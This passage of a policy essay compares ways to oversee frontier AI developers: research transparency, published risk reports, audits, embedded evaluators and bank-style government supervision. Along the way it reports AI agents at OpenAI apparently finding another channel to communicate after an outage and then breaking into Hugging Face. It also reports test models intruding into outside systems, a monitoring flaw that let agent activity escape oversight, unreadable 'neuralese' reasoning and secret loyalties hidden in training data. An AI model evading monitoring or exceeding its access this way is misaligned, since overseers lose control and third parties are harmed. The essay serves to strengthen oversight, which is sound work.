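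The AI Futures Project compares this with two more secretive arrangements, both of which would also let finished models leave to serve customers.

| Arrangement | Who can study the research | What else leaves the site | Estimated share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly everything outside the closed store | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site | Redacted reports that both governments approve, and the researchers when they go home | 47% |
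| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with anyone outside | Nothing | 14% |

The AI Futures Project calls the percentages very rough and says it would welcome estimates from security experts, since it has no such experts itself. If the percentages are about right, the largest loss of secrecy comes from letting researchers go home, which raises the leak from 14% to 47% because people can memorise an algorithm. Opening the research to everyone adds another 20 points. A government that would never confine its researchers has therefore already accepted most of the leakage that full openness would cause.

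The choice depends on whether covert AI projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. The AI Futures Project thinks bad regulation is, partly because officials who could consult only the company's own employees would rely on people with an enormous conflict of interest. It hopes to limit the harm from leaks by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. That defence depends on the wider deal, because a single country that published its algorithms while everyone else kept racing would help its rivals.

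Total transparency would also weaken some of the incentives to race. A company might be tempted to train models that reason in neuralese, which people cannot read, because a rival might do so first. If every algorithm were published immediately, rivals could copy it, so the company would make its models harder to monitor without gaining a lead.

The AI Futures Project admits that publicity could make some safety research worse, because a company that knew it could not hide an embarrassing result might avoid the experiment and do research that looked good instead. It also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan, which is a serious problem because the plan needs their support.

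### Krier's objections

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, published the best-known attack on Plan A. The AI Futures Project's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, quotes it at length.

Plan A would let governments monitor data centres' network connections and shut down most of the computing power used for training. Krier's most important objection is that its verification system is designed to catch companies and countries that break the agreement, and does much less to stop governments abusing their new powers. The AI Futures Project replied that the US government can already hijack a company under emergency production law or destroy its revenue with export controls, and that Plan A would let the public see what the government was doing. Events in June support the reply, since nobody outside the process could tell whether the order against Anthropic was justified. But a president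 who can already issue such an order might find it easier to control an industry that had moved its research to monitored campuses.

Krier also doubts that the public could ever see what Chinese regulators are doing and why. The reply gives reasons China might want a deal, mainly that it is behind and expects to stay behind, but does not explain why a secretive state would regulate in the open.

Krier and the AI Futures Project agree that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from inventing better algorithms, but they disagree about whether that is bad. Krier considers it a drawback, while the AI Futures Project says it is the intended effect, because nobody can uninvent a dangerous algorithm.

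The reply also claimed that training code and data are far easier to audit than a model's weights. A commenter wrote underneath that he would rather have the weights if he had to audit a model today, because researchers have more techniques for examining them. A representative of the AI Futures Project then conceded that most of the training data would sit in the closed store, where only AI systems could audit it in full. This concession matters because someone who wanted to train a secret loyalty into a model could hide it in the data, and the public would depend on an AI to find it.

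Several commenters thought the reply treated ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations. One doubted that governments and companies would ever accept total transparency. The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A could work with filtered transparency, so someone could reject the most open version without rejecting the whole plan.

Publication would also leave decisions with people who can explain the evidence away. Plan A lists ways it might fail, including regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who approve safety arguments because they want to believe them. FAA managers had plenty of evidence about helicopters near Washington's airport and did not act on it. Making that evidence public would have made it harder to ignore, as complaints on Weibo were for Chinese officials, but some people would still have ignored it.

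### Publishing the evidence about risk

Kokotajlo once asked companies for much less. He and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and looked for something they could both support. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), they proposed four measures. A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability in a model it was still developing, without revealing how it had produced the capability. It would publish the goals it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the models will not cause a catastrophe, but no regulator would have to approve those reasons. Finally, whistleblowers would have legal protection.

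This would be a small burden on companies, and it would cover models that they use only internally, which SB 53's public reports do not. But each company would judge for itself when it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on that judgement, since the company privately thought it might already have passed the point that its public report said it had not reached. Ball and Kokotajlo also suggested that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company, but with so few companies at the frontier, readers would often guess which one it was.

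Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that a company's risk report gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk that outsiders could not otherwise see. The report would not have to reach a verdict on that risk, but it would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees about their concerns, and dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

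Redwood prefers this to a safety case because someone who sets out to argue that a model is safe tends to look for reasons to think so. Haddon-Cave reached a similar conclusion after the Nimrod disaster and recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases". A reader commented that changing the name would not make researchers more candid about extreme dangers. That is probably right if nothing else changes.

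The best argument against risk reports, which Redwood raises against its own position, is that they put the burden of proof on critics rather than companies. This matters because evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. If a company has to prove safety and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas if critics have to prove danger and fail, the natural conclusion is that the company may carry on. Redwood accepts that the burden belongs on the company, but expects that a company asked for a safety case would write a bad one and proceed. It suggests including a safety case in the risk report so that reviewers can criticise it.

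Some text would have to remain secret. Under Redwood's proposal, the company would publish its rules for redaction and remove only important intellectual property and very dangerous information. Outside experts, publicly named and with no financial ties to the company, would read what it had removed and say whether it had followed its rules and whether readers were missing important evidence. Ideally, Redwood would have several such groups with different outlooks. A group might qualify by putting down a large deposit, gathering signatures or being nominated by a government, and its members might have to promise not to take money from AI companies for five years. These arrangements would make it hard for a company to choose a single friendly reviewer.

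Full reports with outside reviewers would be expensive, so Redwood was open to requiring them only once AI made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic suggest that it has probably passed that point, although METR measured improvement in models rather than in algorithms alone. Anthropic's published risk reports and METR's reviews of them are already a partial trial of the idea.

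The outage of 4 July belonged in a risk report, but the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days, so a periodic report would have come too late to stop it.

### What outsiders can do with a published promise

The law already requires companies to publish a framework that says how they will handle danger, which is simpler than a risk report. Outsiders have used these frameworks to allege breaches, as The Midas Project did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

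Someone still has to find out which safeguards OpenAI had put in place, and a reader with only the public documents cannot easily do so. One disputed allegation is also weak evidence that published frameworks keep companies honest.

Outsiders can allege a breach only when a company has promised something definite, and many companies have carefully avoided doing so. Charnock and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote three companies' frameworks, which say that Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use outside evaluators "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company could go years without using an outside evaluator and still keep such a promise. Redwood Research calls current safety policies "extremely weak and vague" and argues that checking whether companies comply with them is therefore not enough.

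A legislature can require an auditor to check compliance, so that nobody has to rely on a watchdog's guess. Illinois's frontier AI law, for example, makes large companies hire a third party to audit their compliance every year.

### Audits that publish a conclusion

Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that publication alone cannot justify trust. They want audits to go well beyond compliance and examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous in a badly run laboratory. The auditors would see confidential evidence and publish a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full version.

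The published conclusion would state how much assurance the audit gave. The lowest of the four levels is about the best that audits reach today, and at that level auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that the leading companies aim in the near term for the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. Each conclusion would also list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. That would suit AI much better than an annual certificate, because a company can change a model or its safeguards the week after the auditors leave.

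One worry is that companies would pay their own auditors, as factories did in Gujarat. The paper proposes standard terms to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, and urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG. A second layer of oversight is still better than none, but its staff, like the auditors, would need safeguards against being influenced by job offers from those they oversee.

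Many of the paper's signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a bigger market for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the proposal, especially its claim that there will be enough skilled auditors, since those organisations are already short of staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment goes deeper than an ordinary audit because the evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own safety staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators stay permanently, because findings go out of date quickly, and that the company give a reason whenever it refuses a request.

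METR's three weeks at Anthropic show what inspection can reveal. Changing one setting caused Anthropic's systems to mislabel an agent's activity, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR found it.

Visiting evaluators at OpenAI might have been able to prevent the July break-in. They could have learned of the outage on 4 July and asked whether the agents would find another way to communicate, and why the company was not using its normal guardrails. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. However, OpenAI's own staff investigated the outage and did not prevent what followed, and visiting evaluators could have been satisfied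 just as easily.

How much the public would learn depends on the contract. Charnock and colleagues describe four possibilities: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing, and it would have to publish its response to each recommendation. Publishing only a statement that the assessment took place may be worse than publishing nothing, because people might take it to mean that the company had passed.

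They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the report. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments and find something serious in five. If companies block four of those five reports, readers will see 16 reports, only one of them alarming, and may think that about 6% of assessments find serious problems when the true figure is 25%. As they describe the clause, the public would still learn the dates and purpose of every assessment, so readers could count the missing reports and draw their own conclusions. An exit clause might be a reasonable concession to persuade a reluctant company to try an assessment once, but a permanent one would let the company choose which findings people hear about.

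The terms for outside evaluators have been fairly loose so far. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's account of the break-in, except for an agreed description of the work. However, METR said the redactions it had not marked did not matter to its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed to extra visits when the evaluators needed them, so they spent six days there instead of the planned two.

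Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to hesitate. A court could order a company to hand over an evaluator's notes, just as a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers also takes on risks that its less cooperative rivals avoid. But incidents are expensive too, and OpenAI said the break-in had caused great cost and delays to its research. The chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

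Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's views. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. The second idea seems easier while evaluators are scarce, and it lets those who know the company's systems stay.

An evaluator who finds something alarming also needs someone to report it to. The paper proposes that serious concerns go first to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company fails to resolve them. METR's report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no such procedure. Reporting to a government body matters most when the company disagrees with the evaluator, because a private evaluator cannot order a company to do anything.

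### A permanent government supervisor

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. A company would have to accept supervision before training a model above some threshold of computing power. Public officials could then read its internal documents, interview its staff and observe its meetings. If they found a problem, they could advise the company privately, require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

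The advantage is flexibility, because a supervisor with discretion could have asked about the outage without checking whether it met a legal definition of an incident. California's office had to make that check for the break-in. A supervisor can also see several companies at once. After the break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests had got into other organisations' systems, and news reports described a similar case at Meta. An official who had heard about the earliest of these could have warned the other companies, whereas nobody warned TWA after United's near miss.

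Discretion also makes supervision risky. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, act arbitrarily, or take on matters that other regulators handle better. Supervisors would also hold several companies' secrets, which would give hackers a reason to target them. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, and argues that frontier AI is such a case.

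The federal review of 2026 gave officials a good deal of discretion without the clear legal basis that Wills wants. Even with that basis, a supervisor could be lenient without the public noticing, unless the law also required it to publish the reasons for its decisions.

### If the inspector is corrupt or mistaken

All of these designs still rely on somebody's judgement, but they differ in who could notice if it failed.

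| Design | If the inspector is corrupt | If the inspector is honest but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Outsiders can compare how officials treat each company, but the closed store may hide the worst abuse | Anyone with enough skill and money can repeat the analysis |
| Published risk reports | Several named reviewers would have to keep quiet; the company still chooses what evidence to collect | Readers can challenge the reasoning, except where the company has redacted it |
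| Audits with a published conclusion | Another body can withdraw the auditor's accreditation if it finds out | Readers see the conclusion but little of the evidence |
| Embedded assessment | Colleagues outside the company may notice, if they review the work | Readers can challenge a detailed report, but not a bare statement |
| Government supervision | The supervisor can spare a company quietly, or punish it and cite a secret reason | Colleagues may catch the mistake; a court probably will only if a company sues |

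Publishing an inspector's report mainly helps readers correct honest mistakes, because a corrupt inspector can write a false report that looks sound. Publishing the underlying evidence lets readers catch both honest mistakes and corruption.

The advantage of publishing the evidence over publishing inspectors' reports depends on how common corruption is. In the earlier example, an inspector has a 5% chance of being corrupt and an honest one misses 20% of flaws, so 24% of flawed models get through. If readers catch half of the failures they can see, publishing honest inspectors' reports would reduce that figure to 14.5%, and publishing the evidence would reduce it only a little further, to 12%. In the other example, with a 30% chance of corruption and honest inspectors missing only 5% of flaws, publishing reports would cut false clearances from about 34% to 32%, while publishing the evidence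 would cut them to 17%.

A government that trusts its inspectors' honesty but doubts their skill can therefore get most of the benefit from detailed public reports that leave out the most dangerous material. If people have reason to doubt the inspectors' honesty, they need either to see the evidence themselves or to have a second inspector chosen by neither the company nor the first inspector's boss.
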